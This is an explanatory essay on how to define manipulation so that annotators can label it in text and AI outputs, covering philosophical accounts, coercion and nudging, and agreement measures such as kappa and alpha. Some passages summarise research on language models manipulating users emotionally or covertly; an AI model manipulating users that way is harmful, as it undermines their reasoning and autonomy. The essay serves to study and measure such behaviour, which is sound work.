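# Defining manipulation so that it can be labelled in text and AI outputs

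## What is being defined, and what must a definition do to be usable?

In everyday speech, manipulation means steering people by something other than force or honest argument. The word covers a wide range of behaviour, and philosophers, linguists, lawyers and AI developers draw its limits in different places. These differences begin to matter when someone, such as a researcher sorting political speeches or a company checking what its chatbot tells customers, has to decide whether a particular message is manipulative.

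The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) opens with ten everyday tactics that Irving might use to get Tonya to do X when she plans to do Y and he has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might make her feel guilty for preferring Y (a guilt trip), convince her that her friends will scorn her for it (peer pressure), or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his (gaslighting). He might make her feel bad about herself and present X as the remedy (negging), or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship (emotional blackmail). He could also charm her, exaggerate the merits of X, put her in a mood that makes X seem more appropriate than it is, nag her, or heighten a fear she already has about Y.

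People call these tactics manipulation because Irving mostly changes Tonya's mind without giving her a better reason to prefer X. Guilt can sway her whether or not she has anything to feel guilty about. Self-doubt makes Tonya, the person best placed to object, less able to do so. Emotional blackmail does give her a new reason, but only because Irving has attached a penalty to Y in order to create one. Not everyone will accept all ten cases as manipulation, and some depend on facts that the story leaves out. If Y is seriously immoral, for example, perhaps Tonya ought to feel guilty, and Irving may not be manipulating her.

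The word also has wider uses. In debates on free will, philosophers use it for the wholesale reprogramming of a mind, by brain surgery or supernatural means. In politics it extends to changing a person's circumstances, which Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, calls situational manipulation. He separates it from psychological manipulation with a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man turned away by a psychiatric clinic tells the admitting officer his plan, then climbs a water tower. The police take him for a suicide risk and bring him back. He has manipulated the police psychologically, by changing what they believe. The officer, who knew the plan, believes nothing new but now has little choice except to admit him, so the manipulation of the officer is situational. Redrawing electoral districts can even change a result without changing anyone's decision. People who label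 text deal mainly with psychological manipulation, because someone can change circumstances, for example by redrawing a map, without writing anything to label.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Rational persuasion is influence that works by giving the other person relevant facts and reasons to weigh. A friend who points out that the last train goes at eleven, and that you had better leave now, is using rational persuasion. Coercion leaves the target (the person the influencer hopes to affect) only one acceptable option, usually by threat. The standard example is the robber's "Your money or your life." Kiener uses it in *Coercion*, and also counts plain physical force as coercion.

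Deception means intentionally causing a belief that the deceiver takes to be false, as when a car dealer winds back the mileage. James Mahon's stricter definition also requires that the belief actually be false and that the deceived person play some part in acquiring or keeping it. A nudge, a term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, is a subtle, non-coercive influence on how people decide, meant to improve their choices. A surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate is nudging the patient towards the operation.

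None of these borders is settled, and researchers disagree even on whether manipulation is a kind of persuasion. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in language models, the two overlap. Persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation often works covertly or through emotional weak points. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), persuasion covers every attempt to change belief or behaviour, manipulation is its harmful part, and deception is a special case of manipulation. The political theorist Robert Goodin held instead that all manipulation is deceptive. Nagging is hard to reconcile with this view, because a teenager who asks for a new phone nine times in an evening deceives nobody.

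The boundary with coercion is hard to draw because it is a matter of degree. Emotional blackmail contains a threat, and whether it leaves Tonya an acceptable alternative depends on how much the friendship means to her. Kiener reports a similar dispute over relatives who feel they must donate a kidney, since some writers think strong family expectations can coerce. He also cites an argument that a nudge can coerce. In its example, researchers in El Paso put mirrors inside shopping carts to make shoppers conscious of their weight, and the shame this causes may be a heavy penalty for filling the cart freely.

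Defenders of nudges say that the surgeon must present the figures one way or the other, so choosing the more encouraging way cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a man on a packed subway car, where some bumping is unavoidable, who deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the closing door. The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not excuse using it on purpose. The example rebuts the defenders' argument, but it does not show that the surgeon manipulates anyone. Philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

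### Identifying manipulation and judging it

Many of these disputes involve two questions that people easily confuse. The question of identification is what makes an influence manipulative, and the question of evaluation is what makes manipulation wrong, when it is wrong. A person can answer the first without answering the second. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an interrogator, plays on her guilt until she reveals where it is. Most people would say that he manipulated her and that he was right to do so.

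A definition can also answer both questions at once by making manipulation mean "wrongful influence". Philosophers call such definitions moralised, and their consequences can be seen in definitions of coercion and lying. Kiener explains that, on a moralised view of coercion, a robber who threatens to shoot coerces his victim, but a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" does not coerce the gunman, because the officer's threat is legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives a similar case in Alan Donagan's definition of lying as something one does freely to a fully responsible and rational person. On this definition, nobody can lie to a would-be murderer who demands, on pain of death, to know where his quarry went. Critics find this absurd, because one can surely lie to the murderer, whether or not one should.

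This makes every label a moral verdict. Suppose two annotators agree on what a line from the interrogation, such as "Your mother would be ashamed of you," was meant to do to Tonya. If only one of them thinks the interrogation was justified, that annotator must leave the line unmarked and the other must mark it. They disagree about the ethics of interrogation, but in the data they seem to disagree about language. A count of manipulative messages also cannot be used as evidence that a speaker did wrong, because the annotators had to decide that before they could count.

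The philosopher Allen Wood objects to moralised definitions on related grounds. He argues that moral argument should point to objective facts that give a reason to condemn something, and that words like "manipulation" are more useful when they refer to those facts. Marcia Baron, in Noggle's account of the debate, thinks a good theory has to explain why people commonly disapprove of manipulation. A definition can accommodate both views by referring to a feature that people have independent reason to dislike, such as deceit, without including the moral verdict. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* comes close to this. It treats "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" as the same thing, but distinguishes them from other persuasion by a process, the undermining of a person's reasoning. An annotator can look for signs of that process, but needs separate evidence to judge whether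 it harmed anyone in a given case.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) sets out PUPPET, a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by language models. It separates the two questions into stages. The first stage identifies the influence by how hidden it is and what it works through, such as emotion, social norms or attention. The second covers whether the influence benefits the user or serves a competing interest. This order is more practical for labellers because two people can agree on the first stage and record their disagreement on the second.

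### From a concept to a labelling scheme

An operational definition specifies what to observe and how to decide from it, so that different people can apply it to the same case. "Manipulation undermines a person's reasoning" may be true, but it is not yet an operational definition. It still needs a unit to label, evidence that a labeller can observe in that unit, and a decision rule for choosing a label from that evidence. The codebook, the written set of definitions, examples and rules that annotators follow, contains all of these.

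The choice of unit, such as a sentence or a whole conversation, determines which tactics a labeller can find. A guilt trip may fit into one sentence, but nagging consists of repeated requests, so a labeller needs the whole conversation to identify it. Gaslighting is even harder to label, because "You're remembering it wrong" may be an honest correction. To tell the difference, a labeller would need to know what happened, or at least see a pattern over many turns.

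The evidence and the decision rule are harder to specify. For example, a codebook might define a guilt trip as a message in which the sender mentions a past favour or sacrifice and ties it to a present request. Annotators can apply this rule to "After all I did for you last year, you could at least lend me the car" without knowing whether the recipient's guilt would be deserved. But they would also have to mark a message that reminds someone of a real debt. A rule that reserved the label for excessive guilt would be closer to what people mean by a guilt trip, but annotators would need facts that are not in the text to apply it.

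A usable account of manipulation therefore has to pass three tests:

1. Does it fit clear cases, marking the tactics that nearly everyone calls manipulation and sparing ordinary advice?
2. Can a labeller observe the evidence that it requires?
3. Do annotators who apply it separately reach the same labels?

A definition that does better on one test may do worse on another. The looser guilt-trip rule does well on the second test and probably on the third, but it does somewhat worse on the first than a stricter rule would.

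### Measuring errors and agreement

When a trustworthy answer key exists, a labeller can be scored on precision and recall. Precision is the share of marked messages that are manipulative. Recall is the share of manipulative messages that the labeller marked. Suppose 10 messages in 100 are manipulative. A cautious labeller who marks 4, all correctly, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4. A less cautious one who marks 30 and catches 9 of the 10 has a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.9. Which is better depends on the use, because a firm screening its chatbot may accept false alarms that would be intolerable in a charge against a person.

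The reference labels for manipulation are usually human judgements. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) explains that when researchers cannot check labels against the truth, they check whether different people following the same process produce the same labels. The annotators must follow written guidelines, work independently, come from a well-defined population, and label a representative sample. If they disagree too much, the researchers revise the guidelines and test again.

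Counting how often annotators agree is not enough, because some agreement comes from chance. Artstein's example is the search for rare passages about the renaming of genes, which make up about 200 of 19,000 words. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with not one in common, would still agree that 98% of the words belong to no such passage. An agreement coefficient corrects for this by measuring how far annotators agree beyond chance. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

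kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It equals 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 messages as manipulative and give the same label to 86.

| | Second annotator marks | Second annotator does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator marks | 3 | 7 |
| First annotator does not mark | 7 | 83 |

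If the two annotators each marked a tenth of the messages at random, both would mark a given message with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and neither would mark it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. The 86% agreement comes almost entirely from messages that neither annotator marked. They agreed on only 3 of the 17 messages that at least one of them marked.

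Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) shows that alpha works for any number of annotators, allows missing labels, and can treat small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones. This suits schemes that ask how manipulative a message is, and large projects where no annotator reads every message. For the 100 messages above, observed disagreement is 0.14 and expected disagreement is about 0.18, so alpha is about 0.23, nearly the same as kappa.

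The threshold for acceptable agreement is a convention. Artstein reports that computational linguists tend to accept values above 0.8 as reliable and sometimes settle for somewhat less. A single overall figure can also hide poor agreement on part of the data. When four annotators rated how coherent a computer character's replies were, alpha was 0.786 overall but only 0.097, close to chance, on the off-topic replies, which made up about half the data. Annotators labelling a collection that mixes blatant scams with small talk could likewise reach a good overall figure while disagreeing about doubtful cases, such as a possible guilt trip.

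Annotators can agree closely and still label text incorrectly. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. If a codebook told annotators to mark every message containing the word "sorry", alpha, a measure of agreement, would be close to 1, but the labels would have almost nothing to do with manipulation.

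## Does manipulation work by making people think or choose badly?

Many philosophers define manipulation by what goes wrong in the target's mind. The target reasons badly, feels something the situation does not warrant, or makes a choice she herself thinks is a mistake. Most of these definitions treat manipulation as a way of bypassing or undermining reason, a form of trickery, or a form of pressure.

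### Bypassing or subverting reason

On the simplest version, a manipulator bypasses the target's reasoning altogether. The usual example is the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which the words "Drink Coke" appear too briefly to notice and the viewer then buys one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate how well such methods work. Even if they worked perfectly, a definition based on them would be too strict, because none of Irving's ten tactics bypasses Tonya's reasoning completely. When he makes her feel guilty, for example, she still thinks about what to do.

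Moti Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) gives a case in which the manipulator depends on the target's reasoning. Jones is running for President of the United States and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God and scripture, but he quotes scripture at public appearances so that these voters will think he is like them. If they vote for him because of it, he has plausibly manipulated them. Yet they used reasoning to decide, inferring from the quotations that Jones shared their outlook and taking that as a reason to support him. If they could not draw that inference, his plan would fail. A devout candidate could give the same speech without manipulating anyone.

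A defender of this approach can instead claim that manipulation subverts reasoning without bypassing it. Gorin tests several versions of this claim. In one, the manipulator puts the target in a state of mind in which they cannot reason well, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law that will increase the officials' own power. This leaves out manipulators who only exploit a flaw that the target already has, such as a cognitive bias. Claudia Mills offers a broader version, in which a manipulator presents bad reasons as good ones. Her version fits Jones, since his quotations are a poor reason to think that he shares anyone's faith.

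Gorin replies that people who care only whether a reason persuades will use a good one whenever it persuades best. His example is a candidate, Green, who is running only to cut greenhouse gas emissions and knows she would lose if she said so. She finds out which other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively, wins, and then pursues her climate policies, which most of her voters oppose. Gorin asks the reader to suppose that the popular policies were also the right ones. The voters then had good reasons for their choice, but Green still seems to have manipulated them.

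This case is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because Mills could say that Green's voters had a gap in their reasons. They reasoned well about the policies she discussed, but she kept from them a fact that would have changed many of their votes. Gorin's other example is harder to explain away. Someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months' time. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, true information and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If you later read about the plan in his journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along, although an honest friend might have sent you the same messages.

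Philosophers who define manipulation as any non-rational influence include too much. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may give smokers no new information, but they are not obviously manipulative. Parents often ask a child how she would feel if someone took her toy, which appeals to feeling more than to fact. Dressing up for a job interview is also an attempt at non-rational influence, because one good suit tells an employer very little about the person wearing it. A philosopher could broaden the idea of reason to include some appeals to emotion, but the definition would then have to specify which ones, and that is close to the question it was supposed to answer.

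### Trickery

The trickery account is attractive mainly because it answers that question. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) starts from eight varied cases, including a swindler who poses as a police officer, Satan tempting the fasting Christ to turn stones into bread, and an adult who sulks until a friend gives in. In another, students supposedly paid attention to the psychologist B. F. Skinner only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle argues that in every case someone is trying to lead another person astray.

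He compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that have ideal settings. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it only when it is relevant. A desire should match the person's own view of what she has most reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it. Manipulative action is the attempt to move any of these levers away from its ideal setting, or further from it. If the attempt succeeds, the person has a faulty mental state, that is, a belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention that is mistaken or out of proportion by some standard.

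Two of Noggle's examples show how this can happen without a lie. In one, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Paul, who secretly dislikes her, stokes Peter's disappointment until it becomes anger, although only regret is appropriate. In the other, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack expects Jill to give in more easily when she is anxious, so he reminds her that her employer may soon lay people off. The reminder is true, but it has nothing to do with the holidays.

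The same techniques can also move people towards the ideal. Suppose someone describes starving children in vivid detail because he thinks his listener gives their suffering too little weight. Noggle calls this non-rational counselling and does not regard it as manipulation. He takes the same view of a therapist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgement. He therefore rejects any definition that just lists manipulative techniques. A codebook based on such a list might tell annotators to mark every appeal to pity, which would put an honest famine appeal in the same category as a fraudulent one.

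Gorin objects that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulators, who try to get people to do what the manipulator believes they have good reason to do. Noggle's definition can cover some of these cases, because it concerns the target's state of mind as well as her actions. On this definition, a doctor who invents a frightening statistic to get a patient to quit smoking acts manipulatively, because he tries to give her a false belief, even though he wants her to do something good.

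Tactics that involve no faulty mental state are a more serious difficulty. When Irving uses emotional blackmail, Tonya rightly believes his threat to withdraw his friendship, and she may give that loss the weight it deserves. A parent whose teenager nags for a phone is in a similar position. Noggle's 1996 paper explains some sulking, because a person who sulks may want his wishes to seem more important than they are, but it does not explain pressure that the target understands and weighs correctly.

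### Pressure

The pressure account starts from cases that the trickery account misses. In an early version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but he feels intimidated and agrees because this seems likely to improve relations with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King place manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most.

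Michael Kligman and Charles Culver suggest that an influence becomes coercive rather than manipulative when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. When the pressure is weaker than that, nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are clear cases of manipulation, because each makes refusing more unpleasant or gives it worse consequences.

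The pressure account does not cover trickery without pressure. In *Othello*, Iago uses hints and a misplaced handkerchief to persuade Othello that his wife is unfaithful, but he does not penalize Othello for doubting him. Jones's voters would lose nothing by voting for someone else, and a salesman who exaggerates a car's merits does not make it harder for the customer to walk away. Most writers on manipulative pressure accept this, because they claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

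Even this narrower claim is open to doubt, because some pressure short of coercion does not look manipulative. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, the philosopher Anne Barnhill imagines two shoppers who grab the same coat at a clearance sale. One glares and says the other will be sorry if she does not let go. The other expects no harm but feels intimidated and lets go. Barnhill would call this intimidation, not manipulation. If she is right, a labeller who marked every message that made refusal unpleasant as manipulative would also mark messages that are merely rude.

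A definition could cover both kinds of case by saying that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. Joel Rudinow, whose water-tower case illustrated situational manipulation, similarly proposed that a manipulator either deceives the target or plays on a supposed weakness. This covers more of the clear cases than trickery or pressure alone, but it does not explain why people use one word for two such different things. Patricia Greenspan suggests instead that manipulation contains elements of both deception and coercion. This fits a teenager who exaggerates how much his friends will despise a classmate for not smoking, but not Iago, who uses no pressure, or a teenager who only nags.

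### Noggle's unified account

Noggle has since argued that manipulation, whether by trickery or pressure, works by getting the target to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, while pressure produces a faulty choice because the target gives in against her own better judgement, a weakness philosophers call akrasia. He defends this theory in his book *Manipulation* (2025) and discusses it again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026).

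Nagging shows how the explanation works. A parent has decided that a new phone would be a waste of money, but the teenager keeps asking, and by the ninth request the parent wants peace more than anything else. The parent buys the phone while still thinking the right answer was no. The parent's beliefs about the phone are all true, so the mistake lies in the choice. The robber's victim, by contrast, makes no mistake when he hands over his wallet, since losing the money is plainly better than being shot. The theory therefore offers a way to distinguish manipulative pressure from coercion without measuring how strong the pressure is.

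An early form of the idea appears in the 1996 paper, where temptation counts as manipulation because it makes a person most want something she does not think is best. In the later theory, giving in to pressure is the same kind of mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle thinks he can also state the theory in terms of how well people respond to their reasons, which brings it closer to the view that manipulation undermines reason.

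The theory depends on the claim that people who yield to manipulative pressure act against their better judgement, but some of the standard examples do not fit. The doctor's patient may think that one unnecessary prescription is worth accepting to keep a good relationship with the only doctor in town. Tonya may decide, after careful thought, that Y is not worth losing a friend over. Neither of them is weak-willed, because each has considered the options, which someone else has made worse, and picked the one they think best.

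Noggle could answer that the patient overvalues the doctor's goodwill and so does have a faulty mental state. That may be true of some patients, but there is no reason to assume it is true of all of them. Noggle could also say that Irving's threat is not manipulation when Tonya yields to it for good reasons. Then the same threat would count as manipulation when made to a weak-willed friend but not when made to a calculating one. This is a serious problem for the theory, because emotional blackmail is one of the examples it was meant to explain. Shlomo Cohen, who has questioned the claim about akrasia, thinks that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture manipulation, and that cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees.

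Defining manipulation in terms of attempts raises a further problem. The teenager who wants a phone probably does not care whether his parent gives in through weakness or after sensibly deciding that a quiet house is worth the money. If manipulation requires him to intend that his parent make a mistake, ordinary nagging may not qualify. If it requires only that the parent make a mistake, an observer has to know what the parent thought best when giving in.

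### Barnhill and the target's self-interest

Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's 1996 account but thinks that it covers too much. She tests it with pairs of similar cases, one of which involves Mike and his daughter Janice. In the first case, Mike does not want Janice to spend her money on a holiday in Brazil, so he tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels guilty and cancels. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and Mike tells her all weekend that what she did was wrong, until she feels guilty and returns it. Barnhill regards only the first case as manipulation. Noggle's account can explain the difference if Mike thinks that guilt is excessive for a holiday but appropriate for embezzlement.

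Barnhill argues that the account fails when someone makes another person too self-interested. In her invented example, the political adviser Karl Rove persuades President George W. Bush to approve torture and invade Iraq by telling him that this will make him look tough and get him re-elected. In the story, Rove knows that winning an election is far too selfish a motive for invading a country. He has therefore moved Bush away from the ideal, and the account would count this as manipulation. But Barnhill thinks that Rove has only given Bush information and advice.

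Barnhill first tries adding that the target must end up acting against her own interests. She rejects this condition because a nurse can manipulate a stubborn patient into taking heart medicine that may save his life, by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. Barnhill then proposes that manipulation makes people fall short of an ideal in ways that typically do not serve their interests, or are unlikely to do so in the situation at hand. Taking medicine to please someone who flirts with you falls short in this way, even when the result is good, but calculating too selfishly usually does not. In plainer terms, she suggests, manipulators play on weaknesses such as vanity, gullibility and a readiness to feel guilty.

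Barnhill also excludes the kind of intimidation the shopper uses, and lying, which Noggle counts as manipulation. She admits that these exclusions may seem ad hoc. Her appeal to self-interest also has awkward results. Suppose a lobbyist stokes an official's greed until the official neglects his duties for a job that makes him rich and happy. Many people would say that the lobbyist manipulated him, but the case does not meet her condition because the greed serves his self-interest.

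The word "typically" helps annotators. An annotator reading a message that flatters someone's vanity can judge whether acting from vanity usually serves people well, but would find it much harder to learn whether it served this recipient well this time.

### Whose standard decides what is faulty?

Every account that mentions a faulty state of mind needs a standard for calling it faulty, which could be the manipulator's, the target's or an objective one. In 1996 Noggle chose the manipulator's. He doubted that there is any objective standard for how angry or worried a person should be, since reasonable people often disagree. He also wanted manipulation to resemble lying. A person who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, and a person who tries to lead someone astray is likewise acting manipulatively even if he is wrong about the right path. Finally, he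 argued that people can check whether they are breaking a rule against manipulation only if the rule refers to something they know, and they know their own standards better than anyone else's.

The choice of standard can reverse the label. Suppose a storm is coming and Dana tells her brother Sam, who lives by a river, "If you stay in that house tonight, you could drown in your bed." Sam is terrified and drives to her house. He believes people should never base a decision on fear. The table shows how each standard classifies Dana's warning in two versions of the story.

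| Version of the story | Dana's standard | Sam's standard | Objective standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is grave, but Dana thinks it is slight and wants a babysitter | Manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| The danger is slight, but Dana has misread the forecast and thinks it is grave | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |

By Dana's own standard, her insincerity counts as manipulation and her honest mistake does not. An objective standard gives the opposite results, because it depends only on whether Sam's terror fits the real danger. By Sam's standard, even a sincere and accurate warning would be manipulation if it influenced him through fear.

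Noggle accepts some surprising consequences of his choice. A racist who sincerely believes that people ought to fear another group is not manipulating them when he stirs up that fear, though Noggle condemns him on other grounds. The same goes for a child who sulks because he thinks his wishes matter more than anyone else's. James Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, describes a television minister who has preached for ten years that the end times are near while advertising emergency food, shelters and weapons on the same show. She has become quite wealthy. If she believes what she preaches and thinks her viewers should be afraid, she is not manipulating them by her own standard.

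Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, presses this objection with a character called Egon, who is convinced that other people's minds are in the ideal state when they serve his interests. Egon lies, flatters and plays on emotions to get what he wants, but by his own standard he never leads anyone astray, so on such an account his selfish acts never count as manipulation. Werner objects that the more self-centred people's ideas of what is good for others are, the less of their behaviour counts as manipulation, although self-centredness seems to make manipulation more likely.

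Werner adds that innocent acts also count as manipulation under this standard. In a moment of weakness, Egon feels sorry for someone and is kind and honest to her, though he believes he is leading her away from her ideal state. On Werner's reading of Noggle, this kindness is manipulation. Noggle might reply that Egon foresees leading her astray but isn't trying to. That may answer the objection about kindness, but not the one about the selfish lies.

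The other standards also have problems. If manipulation is judged by the target's own standard, then, as Noggle says, people may not know whether they are manipulating someone, because they do not know what she thinks she ought to feel. Werner notes that this standard also fails to protect the people who most need it. Someone with an irrational sense of guilt may believe that she deserves to feel terrible whenever she refuses a favour. When a relative exploits this, her guilt matches her own ideal, so by her standard the relative has not manipulated her.

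Jason Hanna defends an objective standard, which condemns both Egon and the relative. But under this standard, one person can manipulate another even when both sincerely believe, perhaps after careful reflection, that the change is for the better. Werner finds this counterintuitive. The standard also faces Noggle's original doubt about whether anyone can say objectively how much anger or hope a situation calls for.

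Noggle has since shifted his position somewhat. Werner reports that in 2018 Noggle proposed using the influencer's standard to decide whether a person is guilty of manipulation, and suggested that objective criteria might suit policy questions better, such as whether to let doctors use nudges. As Werner reads it, the mistake account seems to leave open who decides what counts as a mistake, although Noggle describes it as an extension of his earlier view. Barnhill has also changed her definition. Her workshop draft requires intention and refers to the manipulator's ideals, but the version she published in 2014 drops the word "intentionally" and refers to "ideals" without saying whose. She has also suggested that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

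The 2018 proposal suits labelling in one respect, because a company that screens messages is usually setting policy rather than deciding whether someone is guilty. But Werner warns that the proposal could give the word different meanings in its two uses. A count of messages that are manipulative by an objective standard would include honest mistakes like Dana's, so readers would be wrong to take it as a count of dishonest speakers.

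### What a labeller would have to know

Noggle himself doubts that outsiders can often apply his account. Suppose Smith makes Jones very angry. To decide whether Smith acted manipulatively, an observer needs to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and how Smith expects his words to change that. Noggle concludes that it makes more sense to ask people to examine their own intentions than to set up a system of blame. Friends and family, he points out, are best placed to know what a speaker thinks and expects, but an annotator is usually a stranger.

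A text sometimes reveals the speaker's own standards. If Jones's campaign had kept a memo in which he mocked the verses he had been quoting, an annotator with both documents would have strong evidence of insincerity. Contradictory promises to different audiences are weaker evidence, because the speaker may have changed his mind. A single message rarely contains such evidence.

The truth of a claim is easier to establish. The text shows what the speaker asserted, and an annotator with access to other sources can often check it. Checking claims does not help much with omissions. One of Noggle's eight cases is a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning that a very high percentage of donations goes on overheads, including large salaries. Every sentence in its appeal could be true. An annotator would notice the problem only after looking up the charity's accounts, or if the codebook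 had a rule to mark any appeal that does not state the fundraiser's costs.

When the issue is pressure, the labeller needs to know how it affected the target. The teenager's messages show the nagging, but not whether the parent gave in against her better judgement. A reply such as "Fine, have it, but I know I'll regret this" would be some evidence that she did, so a labeller can judge better from the whole exchange than from the requests alone.

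The text also shows which emotion a speaker appeals to and what facts he offers in support of it, but not how much emotion those facts justify. Barnhill recalls disagreeing with her friends about Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" speeches. She thought some of the speeches were manipulative because they inspired hope without the content to justify it. Most of her friends thought the hope was appropriate, while others agreed it was unwarranted but saw nothing wrong with that. A transcript could not have settled their disagreement, which was about how hopeful a voter ought to be.

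## Must manipulation be hidden, intended or harmful?

Iago's plot in *Othello* would fail if Othello found out about it. Iago also intends the result, which is a disaster for Othello, who kills his wife. Many definitions of manipulation require at least one of secrecy, intent and harm, but these don't always occur together. A guilt trip can be obvious to everyone involved, a friend may sulk without any plan, and a nurse can manipulate a patient into taking medicine that saves his life.

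### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum discuss cases such as advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers and the psychological profiling of voters.

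Covertness, the degree to which the target is unaware of how someone is trying to influence them, seems to separate manipulation from persuasion, where the speaker wants the other person to see the reasons, and from coercion such as robbery, where the victim has to understand the threat. Covertness also suggests why manipulation is wrong, since people cannot consent to an influence they do not notice and may fail to resist it. Susser and colleagues conclude that manipulation threatens autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that a person can be fully autonomous and still be manipulated. They think only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces anyone's autonomy.

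Open guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. In Barnhill's example, Janice can know exactly what her father is doing and still feel guilty enough about her holiday in Brazil to cancel it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) adds two commercial examples. In the first, an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and the buyers recognise the trick but still like the house more. In the second, a "roach motel" subscription is easy to start and exhausting to cancel, and the subscriber notices every obstacle.

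Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, set out several replies for a defender of covertness. The defender could classify open guilt trips as coercion, but Janice can still go to Brazil and put up with her father's reproaches, which most people would call an acceptable option. The defender could instead require only that the manipulator try to hide the influence, but Janice's father makes no such attempt. Or the defender could distinguish two kinds of awareness, since people may know in the abstract that an app is influencing them but not notice it while they are absorbed. This reply fits social media better than Janice's case, and it makes the covertness condition very hard to test, because any influence that succeeds might count as partly hidden.

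Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They think manipulation probably has to be covert. On their view, people who are aware of an influence and meaningfully assent to it are being persuaded, and people who are aware of it but do not assent are being coerced. This rules out open manipulation, and it conflicts with the definition of coercion they take from Allen Wood, which requires that the person have no acceptable alternative. A parent who gives in to nagging is aware of the influence and does not assent to it, but still has more than one acceptable option.

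The condition can also cover too much, depending on what must stay hidden. Klenk lists the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the way the message was produced as possibilities. If hiding how a message was produced were enough, any AI-written message that did not disclose its origin would be manipulative, even one that correctly gave the time of the last train. If a hidden mechanism were enough, much ordinary influence would qualify, because people seldom know how their own snap judgements work. Susser and colleagues avoid these results by also requiring that the influence exploit a vulnerability, but then covertness alone no longer distinguishes manipulation from other influence.

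Klenk also has a moral objection to defining manipulation as hidden. If influence stops counting as manipulation once the target notices it, the obvious remedy is to train the public to be more alert, but perhaps regulators should restrain the manipulator instead.

Covertness is difficult to measure even when researchers can question the target. Carroll and colleagues point out that people may be wrong about what a system did to them, and that designers do not fully understand their own systems either. Asking people whether an AI system changed their behaviour may also prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, for example by asking them to predict what it will do. But someone who knows how a recommender generally works may not notice what it did on a particular occasion. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023)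 treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation that fails in cases such as guilt trips. A labeller with only the text can see whether a message discloses that it is an advertisement, but not whether the reader noticed.

### Intention, recklessness and carelessness

Susser and colleagues also require that the manipulator act intentionally. In an example from Marcia Baron that seems to support them, someone apologises for manipulating a friend and adds, "I didn't mean to; I didn't realize I was manipulating you." The apology sounds odd because it treats manipulation as something one can do by accident, like stepping on someone's foot.

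The weaker version of the intention requirement says only that a manipulator must be able to form intentions, which rules out the weather. The stronger version requires an intention with a particular content, such as Noggle's attempt to lead someone astray. Baron's condition lies between them. She thinks a manipulator must intend to get the other person to do something and must go about it with too little concern for that person as an agent, but need not see this as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe this as recklessness about the means. A fundraiser who wants a donation and says whatever seems likely to get it would meet Baron's condition, even if he has never asked himself whether his methods are fair.

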